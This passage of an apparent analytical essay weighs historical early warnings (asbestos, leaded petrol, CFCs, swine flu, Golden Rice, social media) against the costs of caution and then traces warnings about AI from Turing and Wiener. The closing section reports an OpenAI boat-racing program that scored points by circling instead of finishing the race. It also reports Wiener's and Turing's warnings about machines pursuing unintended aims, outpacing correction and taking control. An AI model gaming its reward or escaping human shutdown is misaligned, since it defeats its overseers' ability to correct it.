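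The thirteen-year delay still did harm. Some of these gases survive in the atmosphere for more than a century, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, so people will live with the chlorine from those years for decades. A longer delay would have done far more harm. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) quotes a United Nations estimate that controls since 1987 will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The estimate compares the real world with a modelled one, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

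### Why the correction worked

A few large chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most CFCs, so governments could reach nearly all of the supply by regulating a small number of factories. This made CFCs easier to control than asbestos, which had passed through thousands of workshops and building sites.

CFCs could also be replaced. Spray cans could use other propellants, and companies temporarily replaced the CFCs in refrigerators with HCFCs, related gases that break down sooner and do less damage to ozone. The rules allowed exceptions where no substitute existed. Asthma inhalers, for example, stayed exempt until doctors had acceptable alternatives, and *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* describes how the approaching ban set off a race to invent them.

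The evidence on CFCs was unusually easy to interpret. Chemists could measure the gases in air far from any factory, as Rowland's group did from 1978. CFCs were artificial, so nobody could claim that their presence was natural, as Kehoe had claimed about lead. After 1985 governments also had a measurement of the damage itself, made by researchers who did not work for the producers.

It is less certain how much credit the treaty deserves. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* notes some doubt about whether the treaty accelerated the decline, but credits it with strengthening an international coalition that also drew on new American regulations. Some replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and Solomon and colleagues reported unexpected new emissions of several banned substances. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had come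 close to solving the problem "by good fortune rather than good judgement". His view is supported by the fact that the forecasts had missed the Antarctic hole altogether.

### How entrenched the technologies were

The histories of asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs only partly support the assumption, common in arguments against waiting, that a technology becomes harder to change as more people use it.

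Entrenchment can begin before a product has many users. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, which, like lead, prevents engine knock. He told his audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", though making it from farm waste would be expensive. By April 1925 he and his superior were claiming that no alternative to lead existed. Bill Kovarik, who tells the story in Needleman and Gee's chapter, points out that between those dates GM had begun to invest in producing the lead additive. Later, Ethyl refused to let wholesalers handle its product if they used alcohol in other fuels. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling leaded petrol unsafe.

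Spray cans spread much faster, yet they proved easy to change because people wanted the spray and did not care which gas produced it. Hadly (2018), in *Making America great again requires acting on scientific knowledge*, cites 4.5 million aerosol cans in 1947 and 2.3 billion in 1968, a doubling about every 28 months. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs as propellants within four years of the warning.

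When governments did act, it often cost less than opponents had predicted. Industry witnesses warned that removing lead could endanger as many as 50 American refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson recall that only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. An industry advertisement in 1973 claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. West Germany cut the lead in its petrol in 1972 and again in 1976, and the cost to its economy seems to have been insignificant.

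Much of the entrenchment therefore came from companies with money at stake rather than from any real difficulty in doing without the product, which weakens the claim that delay always makes the correction itself more expensive. Asbestos is a partial exception, because every year of use left more of it to be removed from buildings later. Delay is no safer even when a late ban is cheap, because a ban cannot remove the fibres already in workers' lungs or the CFCs already in the air.

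### The Agency's twelve lessons

The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the fourteen cases in its 2001 volume, which included asbestos and CFCs. In shortened form, they advise governments to:

1. respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk;
2. monitor health and the environment over the long term, and research early warnings;
3. look for blind spots and gaps in the science;
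4. remove barriers to learning between disciplines;
5. take account of how people use a product in real conditions;
6. examine claimed benefits as well as risks;
7. compare alternatives, and favour technologies that are robust, diverse and adaptable;
8. use the knowledge of lay and local people as well as experts;
9. consider the assumptions and values of different groups;
10. keep regulators independent of interested parties while still gathering information widely;
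11. remove institutional obstacles to learning and acting;
12. avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting to reduce harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

Some items on the list follow closely from what went wrong. Britain's 1931 rules did not account for the real conditions in which people used asbestos. Toxicologists nearly missed Patterson's evidence because they thought a geochemist had no business discussing human health. Someone who wants to wait for evidence could accept most of the list, since it is largely about getting and using better evidence.

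The twelfth lesson is the contested one, and the agency does not say how strong "reasonable grounds" must be. By any ordinary reading, Britain had them for asbestos by 1930 at the latest. It is harder to say whether the United States had them for leaded petrol in 1925, when nobody had yet found a case of poisoning among the public, but the evidence was certainly strong enough to justify the research the committee requested.

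A second volume followed in 2013. It added cases on leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, passive smoking, the pesticide DDT and others, along with a study of false alarms. The European Environment Agency found that the new cases of harm had three things in common: enough evidence to act much earlier, slow or obstructive companies, and valuable work by independent scientists. The first is partly a result of choosing cases in which the harm was real. The agency also examined newer technologies whose effects were still disputed, such as nanotechnology and mobile phones. It concluded that since 2001 people had been adopting technology faster while governments had been responding to complex problems more slowly.

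### How AI compares

The table sets out the points on which the three cases differ most.

| | Asbestos (Britain) | Leaded petrol (United States) | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1974 |
| Main reason for waiting | Too little evidence, and factories had improved | No proven illness among the public | Ozone loss was only a prediction |
| First effective action | Factory rules in 1931, rarely enforced; stricter controls in the 1980s | EPA rule of 1973, upheld in 1976 | US aerosol ban in 1978; treaty in 1987 |
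| Years from warning to action | 33 on paper, more than 80 in practice | 51 | 4 for the ban, 13 for the treaty |
| Who studied the harm | Inspectors, company doctors and a few outsiders | The industry, until the 1960s | Universities and governments, partly with industry money |
| Substitutes | Available for some uses by the 1940s | Alcohol blends, known from the start | Available for sprays, developed for other uses |
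| What remained afterwards | Fibres in buildings, and cancers for decades | Lead in soil and dust | Gases that can last more than a century |

Like asbestos, AI reaches most people inside other companies' products. A rule that covers only the developers of AI models could miss the places where people come to harm, as the 1931 asbestos rules did. Some possible effects, such as those on children who learn to write with a chatbot, may also take many years to appear. But asbestos was the same mineral in 1998 as in 1898, so old studies stayed relevant. AI developers replace their models so often that they can respond to evidence of harm by pointing to improvements, as the asbestos manufacturers did.

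AI resembles leaded petrol in who holds the knowledge, since AI companies do most of the leading research and decide how much of it outsiders can see. But some heads of AI companies warn about their own products, which Ethyl's never did, and both the European Union and the United States have government institutes that study AI risks. No single company has the near-monopoly on the evidence that Kehoe had. On the other hand, doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, while the gravest harms that people predict from AI have never occurred. There is also no equivalent of a blood test that could reveal slow damage from AI across a whole population.

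Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, which ought to make it easier to regulate, though this advantage shrinks whenever a company publishes a model's weights. AI lacks the other conditions that helped governments agree on the Montreal Protocol. Governments have no agreed measure of AI's danger comparable to the measurements of ozone over Antarctica. A less dangerous gas could cool a refrigerator just as well, but where an AI model's danger comes from its general ability, a safer substitute may be less useful. No government in 1987 believed that giving up CFCs would leave it militarily weaker than its rivals.

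## How often early warnings are wrong, and what needless caution costs

A government that receives a new warning needs to know how often such warnings are right. Histories of disasters like asbestos cannot show this. If scientists issue 100 warnings, a book about ignored warnings that ended in harm will contain only true ones, whether 20 of the 100 were true or only 2.

Histories also tend to leave out true warnings that people heeded. Grabo makes this point about military intelligence in *Warning Intelligence*, noting that a successful warning often goes unnoticed because nobody can prove it prevented a disaster. People also forget many false alarms. The known cases may therefore overstate or understate how often warnings are wrong.

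A better method is to collect the warnings from a certain period and check which proved true. Mazur did this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as fluoridated water, contraceptive pills and nuclear tests. He judged them with 30 to 50 years of hindsight and looked for signs that people could have noticed at the start, such as who raised the alarm, what biases its supporters had and how the press covered it. He thought some of these signs helped separate true warnings from false ones, though not with certainty. But his cases were all alarms that had reached the news, so they are weak evidence about warnings that stayed in scientific journals.

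### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume, its editors invited industry to submit examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. They received none that they considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for examples themselves. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case only if it met two conditions:

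- regulators had suspected a risk and had taken measures against it;
- later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the suspected risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 passed. The table counts the verdicts in their list of cases.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
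| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with true warnings that were ignored. But their test makes this result likely, because it counts an alarm as false only after scientists have shown there is no harm, which is very hard to do. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

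The test also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism. Large studies found no connection and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the test does not count this case. But many British parents refused the vaccine, and the share of two-year-olds in England who had received it fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04.

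The four cases are therefore a minimum. If the 32 unsettled alarms and the 11 unregulated ones were all false too, the total would be 47 of the 88. The share of false alarms on this list could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 53 per cent.

The share could be higher still if some of the 28 "real" risks were not real. Cox (2007) made this criticism of an earlier version of the analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that it had treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The published list gives him some support. It counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the FDA regards it as generally safe. The list can also include real harms that were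 much smaller than the warnings claimed. It counts acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known damage.

These 88 cases would not show how often warnings are wrong, even if every one were classified correctly, because most came from a few books by critics of regulation, who had listed them as false alarms. The study is better evidence of how reliable those critics are, since their lists included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer.

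### The four that passed

Two of the four false alarms had little to do with technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected a plant disease to destroy much of the maize harvest again, so it had farmers plant extra, but the disease did much less damage than the year before. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu.

A new flu strain had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey that January and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of 1918, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of this idea, although a few members apparently rejected it during a break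 because distribution would take too long.

About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government stopped the programme in December. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of the patients had died. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came. More than 4,100 lawsuits over the vaccine followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that they cost the government about $100 million, the same amount it had spent directly.

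The other two cases concerned food. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder tumours in rats. Researchers later found that the mechanism did not appear to apply to humans, and the requirement ended in 2000. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had produced fewer surviving young. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe, and the FDA began approving it again in 1983.

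Hansen and Tickner suggest that needless precautions may do less lasting damage than ignored warnings because people can correct them quickly. This was true of swine flu, where the mistake was obvious within a season, but the saccharin label lasted 23 years and the interruption in irradiation approvals about 15. They also count research and innovation among the benefits of a false alarm. Doctors did learn a good deal about Guillain-Barré syndrome after 1976, but researchers might have learned more with the same money if they had been free to choose the subject.

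### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution can be a good decision even if the alarm proves false. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the harm it would prevent if the warning is true, and *p* the probability that the warning is true. Acting costs *C* in every case. Not acting costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

A large number of false alarms does not by itself show that a government has been too cautious. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a harm of 20, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the harm is above 5 per cent. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings of such harms, each with an 8 per cent chance of being true, and acts on all of them. On average, it spends 100 and prevents 8 harms worth 160 in total, a net gain of 60, even though 92 of the warnings were false.

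Most precautions prevent only part of the harm. If a precaution prevents a fraction *e* of it, the threshold rises to *C* ÷ (*eL*). The table gives the lowest probability at which a precaution costing 1 is worth taking.

| Size of the harm | Prevents all of it | Prevents half | Prevents a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The swine flu programme passes this test, given what people knew at the time. The epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion, not adjusted for inflation. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 4 to 7 per cent. The experts Ford consulted had good reason to think it was higher. But by the same calculation, storing the vaccine might have been the better choice, because it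 would have exposed nobody to side effects unless the epidemic arrived.

*C* should include the side effects of caution. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, point out that excessive caution protects people only if it doesn't take significant resources from other uses or create significant new risks, but it often does both.

The rule is hardest to use when nobody knows *C* or *L*. If the cost could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 and the harm anywhere from 5 to 100, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 40 per cent. The economist Talbot Page, whose 1978 analysis the National Academies summarise, proposed a rule of thumb for such cases. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit at stake, a regulator should need only "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety, not a finding that harm is more likely than not. This works if people agree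 that the harm would be many times greater. If they don't, a less costly precaution helps, because halving *C* halves the threshold whatever *L* is.

The rule gives no guidance if someone treats the possible harm as infinite, as people sometimes do with human extinction. Any probability above zero would then justify any precaution, including opposite ones, because people can also imagine a precaution causing extinction.

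### Nuclear power and coal

The most serious objection to caution is that it can cause deaths. Critics often cite caution about nuclear power, because the usual alternative for many years was coal, whose smoke causes fatal heart and lung disease.

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut down eight of its seventeen reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 working paper, they put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, mainly because of about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they estimated it at 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

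The revision shows that the figure depends heavily on assumptions about which plants would have run and how harmful their smoke is. The total also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life, roughly $8 million in the working paper. Germany's renewable electricity output grew by more than its nuclear output fell, as defenders of the closure point out, but with the reactors still open, the same wind and solar power could have replaced more coal.

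Closing the reactors also removed the risk of an accident, and the *C* ÷ *L* rule gives a rough idea of how large that risk would have to be to make closure worthwhile. Japan's government has put the cost of Fukushima at close to 200 billion euros. Spending 3 to 8 billion a year to avoid a loss of that size makes sense only if the chance of such an accident at the eight reactors is above 1.5 to 4 per cent a year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years with two accidents on that scale, which suggests a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year for eight reactors. Two accidents are too few for a reliable rate, and the calculation leaves out nuclear waste, but the risk would have to be many times the historical rate to justify the cost.

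It is harder to blame caution for coal use in the United States. Critics say that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped construction and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that orders had collapsed before the accident. Of 191 nuclear plants planned or under construction, utilities had delayed 57 by September 1974 and 122 by November 1975. Interest rates had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and utilities were cutting back on coal plants too. Critics can reply that safety rules were one reason reactors became so expensive. Anyone estimating how many deaths American caution caused would first have to separate its effect from the effects of high interest rates and weak demand.

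### Golden Rice

In 2000 the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced a genetically modified rice, now known as Golden Rice, that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and makes infections more deadly. Greenpeace and other campaigners opposed the crop, and for two decades no country allowed farmers to grow it commercially.

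In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade. They assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s and that only regulation and opposition held it back. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, arguing that breeders had not yet produced a variety farmers would want. The original rice contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. In later field trials, the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, found that its leading version yielded less than local varieties.

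The two accounts are partly compatible. The estimate amounts to about 140,000 years of life lost for each year of delay, so the total falls by about that much for each year the rice was not ready for farmers. Strict rules may also have slowed the breeding, because every field trial needed a permit.

Nobody knows how many people would have eaten Golden Rice, either. A 2006 projection for India by Alexander Stein and colleagues found that it might remove from about a tenth to more than half of the burden of vitamin A deficiency, depending largely on how widely people ate it. Vitamin capsules can also prevent the deficiency, so the rice has less benefit where capsules reach most children. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, citing conflicting scientific views about safety.

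Estimates of the harm done by caution about nuclear power and Golden Rice differ by large factors, but even the lowest plausible ones are well above zero. People injured by a product can sue its maker, but those harmed by caution, such as a child in Bihar who goes blind, seldom know that a decision about technology was involved.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from such cases that if the precautionary principle means avoiding any course that may do serious harm, it forbids every course people could take. It forbids both running nuclear reactors, because they might melt down, and closing them, because smoke from the coal burned instead kills people. It also forbids both growing Golden Rice and leaving children without vitamin A.

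Sunstein also explained why people still find the principle helpful. They notice dangers that are vivid or recent, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain they never receive. A reactor accident comes to mind more easily than deaths from coal smoke. The principle then seems to favor one course only because people have overlooked the risks of the other.

He made this objection to the strict version. He did not object to mild wordings such as the Rio Declaration's, and he favoured special precautions against catastrophes, as long as people also considered the downsides of those precautions.

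The European Environment Agency's working definition of the principle addresses part of the objection. Under it, governments should consider "the likely pros and cons" of both action and inaction, and vary the evidence they require according to how harmful a mistake would be. The agency cites the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who suggested in 1965 that "relatively slight evidence" could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, "fair evidence" could justify removing a probable carcinogen from a workplace, and only "very strong evidence" could justify making people give up smoking or fatty food. Hill was in effect applying the *C* ÷ *L* rule without numbers. A pregnant woman loses little by going without a drug for sickness, so a small probability of harm is enough to justify restricting it.

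Weighing both sides in this way stops the principle from forbidding everything, but also from settling disputes. Two governments could follow the agency's definition and still disagree about Golden Rice, because one expects more harm from the crop and the other from the deficiency. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to the principle to vested interests worried about short-term costs, and to scientists who demand very strong evidence. That may describe some critics, but it does not answer Sunstein's question of how the principle deals with the harm that precautions do.

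### Wildavsky on resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, questioned whether governments should try to prevent uncertain dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted *anticipation*, predicting a danger and preventing it, with *resilience*, the ability to recover from whatever happens. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and have good reason to expect. For most others he preferred resilience, because people cannot tell in advance which of many possible dangers will prove real, and money spent on the wrong ones is no longer available when a real one arrives. He also argued that wealth makes people safer, so a rule that slows economic growth may cause more deaths than it prevents.

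An invented example shows how his argument works. Suppose a country has 10 to spend and faces ten possible dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of doing 40 in damage. Preventing any one of them costs 5, so the country can prevent two, which saves 8 on average. If it instead spends the 10 on hospitals, emergency services and reserves that reduce any damage by 40 per cent, it saves 16 on average and is also better prepared for dangers that nobody has thought of. But if one danger has a 60 per cent chance, preventing it saves 24 on average and costs only 5.

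Relying on resilience does not work when the harm cannot be undone. Good hospitals do little for a worker with mesothelioma, and no amount of saved resources can bring back a lost species. Relying on resilience also raises a question of fairness, because some people may die from the mistakes a society learns from. Wildavsky also sometimes misjudged which dangers were exaggerated. For example, he called global warming a needless alarm.

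His argument is most persuasive for the many moderate, reversible harms a new technology may cause. Gans's advice to spend on retraining and cybersecurity before anyone knows what AI will do belongs to the same tradition. Prevention is more important for the few dangers large enough to destroy the institutions people would need to recover.

### Bostrom on the lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the case against caution to superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from age-related illness, and assumes that an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI to Russian roulette, which a person can decline to play, and compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

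His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

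Bostrom does not recommend launching at such odds, because people could wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls faster than people die. In his models the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research progresses slowly but steadily, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and waiting achieves little if there is hardly any. He expects the fastest progress once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

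His assumption about death rates overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 more years of life, he gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people die late in life. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, on his assumption a year's delay must reduce that risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. At the actual death rate, a reduction of about 0.6 points would be enough. The difference shrinks for long delays because today's population would grow old during them.

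How long a delay is justified depends even more on values than on death rates. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. In a note to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse the question for future generations too, but left that out to keep the paper from growing longer. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* did count them, and concluded that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up progress. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises that conclusion and opposes it. Someone who gives substantial weight to future people will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk.

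The models also measure success by average life expectancy, so a gamble that most people would refuse can score well. Bostrom partly allows for this in a version where extra years count for less the more a person already has, which makes the best delays longer. A cure for ageing that did not need superintelligence would also lengthen them, because fewer people would die while waiting.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58, is among the people Bostrom's argument is meant to benefit, but in *Full speed ahead* he reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his results do not imply any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept another one when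 they needed it. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI might advance in a more dangerous leap afterwards. Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these possibilities, so they are subject to the same questions as any other early warning.

### Social media, an unresolved warning

Asbestos and saccharin are easy to classify because researchers eventually agreed about them. Researchers still disagree about social media, but US officials have acted anyway. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), released internal research in which some teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that there was too little evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. That October, 42 state attorneys general took legal action against Meta. According to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41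 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023), they accused the company of knowingly designing addictive features and falsely assuring the public that its platforms were safe for young people.

Researchers disagree about whether social media has caused the rise in depression among teenagers. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that it has, because the rise in several countries began in the early 2010s, when teenagers acquired smartphones. The psychologist Candice Odgers replies that most of the evidence is correlational, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

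The best evidence of causation comes from Facebook's opening to American colleges, one after another, between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students who had just received access with students who did not yet have it, and found that access worsened mental health. But the students were older than the children in the current dispute, and Facebook then had no short videos and no feed like today's.

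The researchers also disagree about what counts as a large effect, and those who call an effect small and those who call it serious can both be right about the same figure. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Suppose for illustration that the link is causal, that half of all teenagers are heavy users, and that 10 per cent of the light users are badly depressed. An effect of this size would raise the share among heavy users to about 12.4 per cent. Those 24 extra cases in every thousand heavy users could mean hundreds of thousands of children in a large country.

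Meta and the states settled on 26 August 2026. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). With a separate agreement in Texas, Meta may have to pay about $18 billion in total, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. Meta will also stop showing how many likes minors' posts receive, and an independent auditor will have extensive access to the company's information.

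The settlement does not prove that the warning was true. Meta denied the allegations, and the states' claims concerned deception and the collection of children's data as well as harm. A company may also settle because it fears a larger verdict. But the measures can be reasonable even if the science remains uncertain, because a time limit that parents can lift is a minor inconvenience for families.

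The terms also depend on what competitors do. NPR reports that if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the default limit will fall to one hour and Meta will pay more. AI companies, by contrast, have mostly made their commitments depend on the results of their own tests.

People disagree about what the experience with social media implies for AI chatbots. Legislators and parents who think early warnings about social media were ignored want limits on chatbots before children become attached to them. California acted on this view in October 2025 with a law requiring companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Sceptics answer that the harm from social media is still in dispute after fifteen years of research, and that a similar panic over chatbots could deprive lonely or struggling children of help.

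The *C* ÷ *L* rule suggests that each side should assess each measure separately. Suppose that chatbots, if they are harmful, would do 100 units of damage to children. A reminder that costs 1 unit and prevents a tenth of the damage is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. A ban for minors that prevents nine-tenths of the damage but costs 30 units, because some children lose a useful tutor or companion, is worthwhile only if the chance is above 33 per cent. A legislator who thinks the chance is about 20 per cent should therefore require the reminder and postpone the ban. These figures are invented, and companies hold much of the data that researchers would need to replace them. For social media, the auditor may be able to supply some of the missing numbers from Meta's information, but only years after most teenagers joined.

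## Warnings about AI and the responses to them, 1951 to 2026

Scientists have warned about intelligent machines for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. For more than sixty years they had arguments but hardly any incidents to support them, so people who waited were not ignoring evidence the way the British government ignored its inspectors' reports on asbestos. Whether they were right to wait depends on what they could have done at the time and how much it would have cost.

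### Turing: a danger within a thousand years

On 15 May 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He argued that a computer with enough storage and the right program could behave like a brain. He thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. He said a thinking machine might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people stayed in charge by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected the species to feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

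Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time for a BBC discussion programme in Manchester. He said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Turing proposed no precautions, and it is hard to think of any that would have made sense. He estimated that imitating a brain would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as Manchester's, and nobody knew how to write the program, so waiting was reasonable. A few mathematicians could have begun to study how people would recognise the "strategic moments" for switching a machine off, but they would have had no thinking machine to examine.

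His forecast about typed answers came true roughly 25 years late. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges in five-minute typed conversations took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

### Wiener: machines too fast to correct

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a more specific warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but argued that they might need longer to do so than the machine needed to finish its task. Criticism of the machine could then be useless "until long after it is relevant".

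Wiener pointed out that to stop a machine, people need information as well as a switch. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles, but they fall because they cannot sense their body's position. People with a very fast machine would be in a similar state, and "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of an automatic bottle factory whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

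The damage done before anyone intervenes is the machine's speed multiplied by the time people take to notice and act. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, the owner has about 1.8 million unsold bottles after six months. If it works ten times as fast, he has 18 million, unless he notices ten times sooner. Wiener therefore wanted people's understanding of machines to improve as fast as the machines' performance.

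He also warned that a machine would pursue the aim people had given it, which might not be the one they intended. A machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country it was supposed to defend. If people could not interfere once the machine had started, they had to be sure of its purpose beforehand.

### Samuel's reply

One of Wiener's examples was an IBM draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer, Arthur Samuel, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions were the programmer's own, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

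Samuel was right about his program, but Wiener's argument applied even to a machine without a will, as long as it obeyed orders quickly and literally. Turing had already addressed Samuel's point in 1951, when he observed that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will result, just as they can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates.

For a long time, events seemed to support Samuel's view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears "largely unjustified". He also noted that computers were by then doing clerical work that Wiener had once thought beyond them.

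The public heard Wiener's warning. U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, and he answered that they might if people did not take a realistic attitude. He blamed "intellectual laziness". Burck (1964) put a similar question to *Fortune* readers in *Will the computer outwit man?* But people mostly argued about jobs. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

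Restricting draughts programs in 1960 would have been absurd, so waiting was again reasonable for most uses of computers. Nuclear weapons were an exception, because Wiener thought armed forces were quite likely to use learning machines to decide when to launch them, and governments could have promised to leave that decision to people without giving up much. The United States and China jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024, 64 years after his article.

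Researchers have since observed the fault he described on a small scale. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored well without finishing the race.

### Good: the last invention

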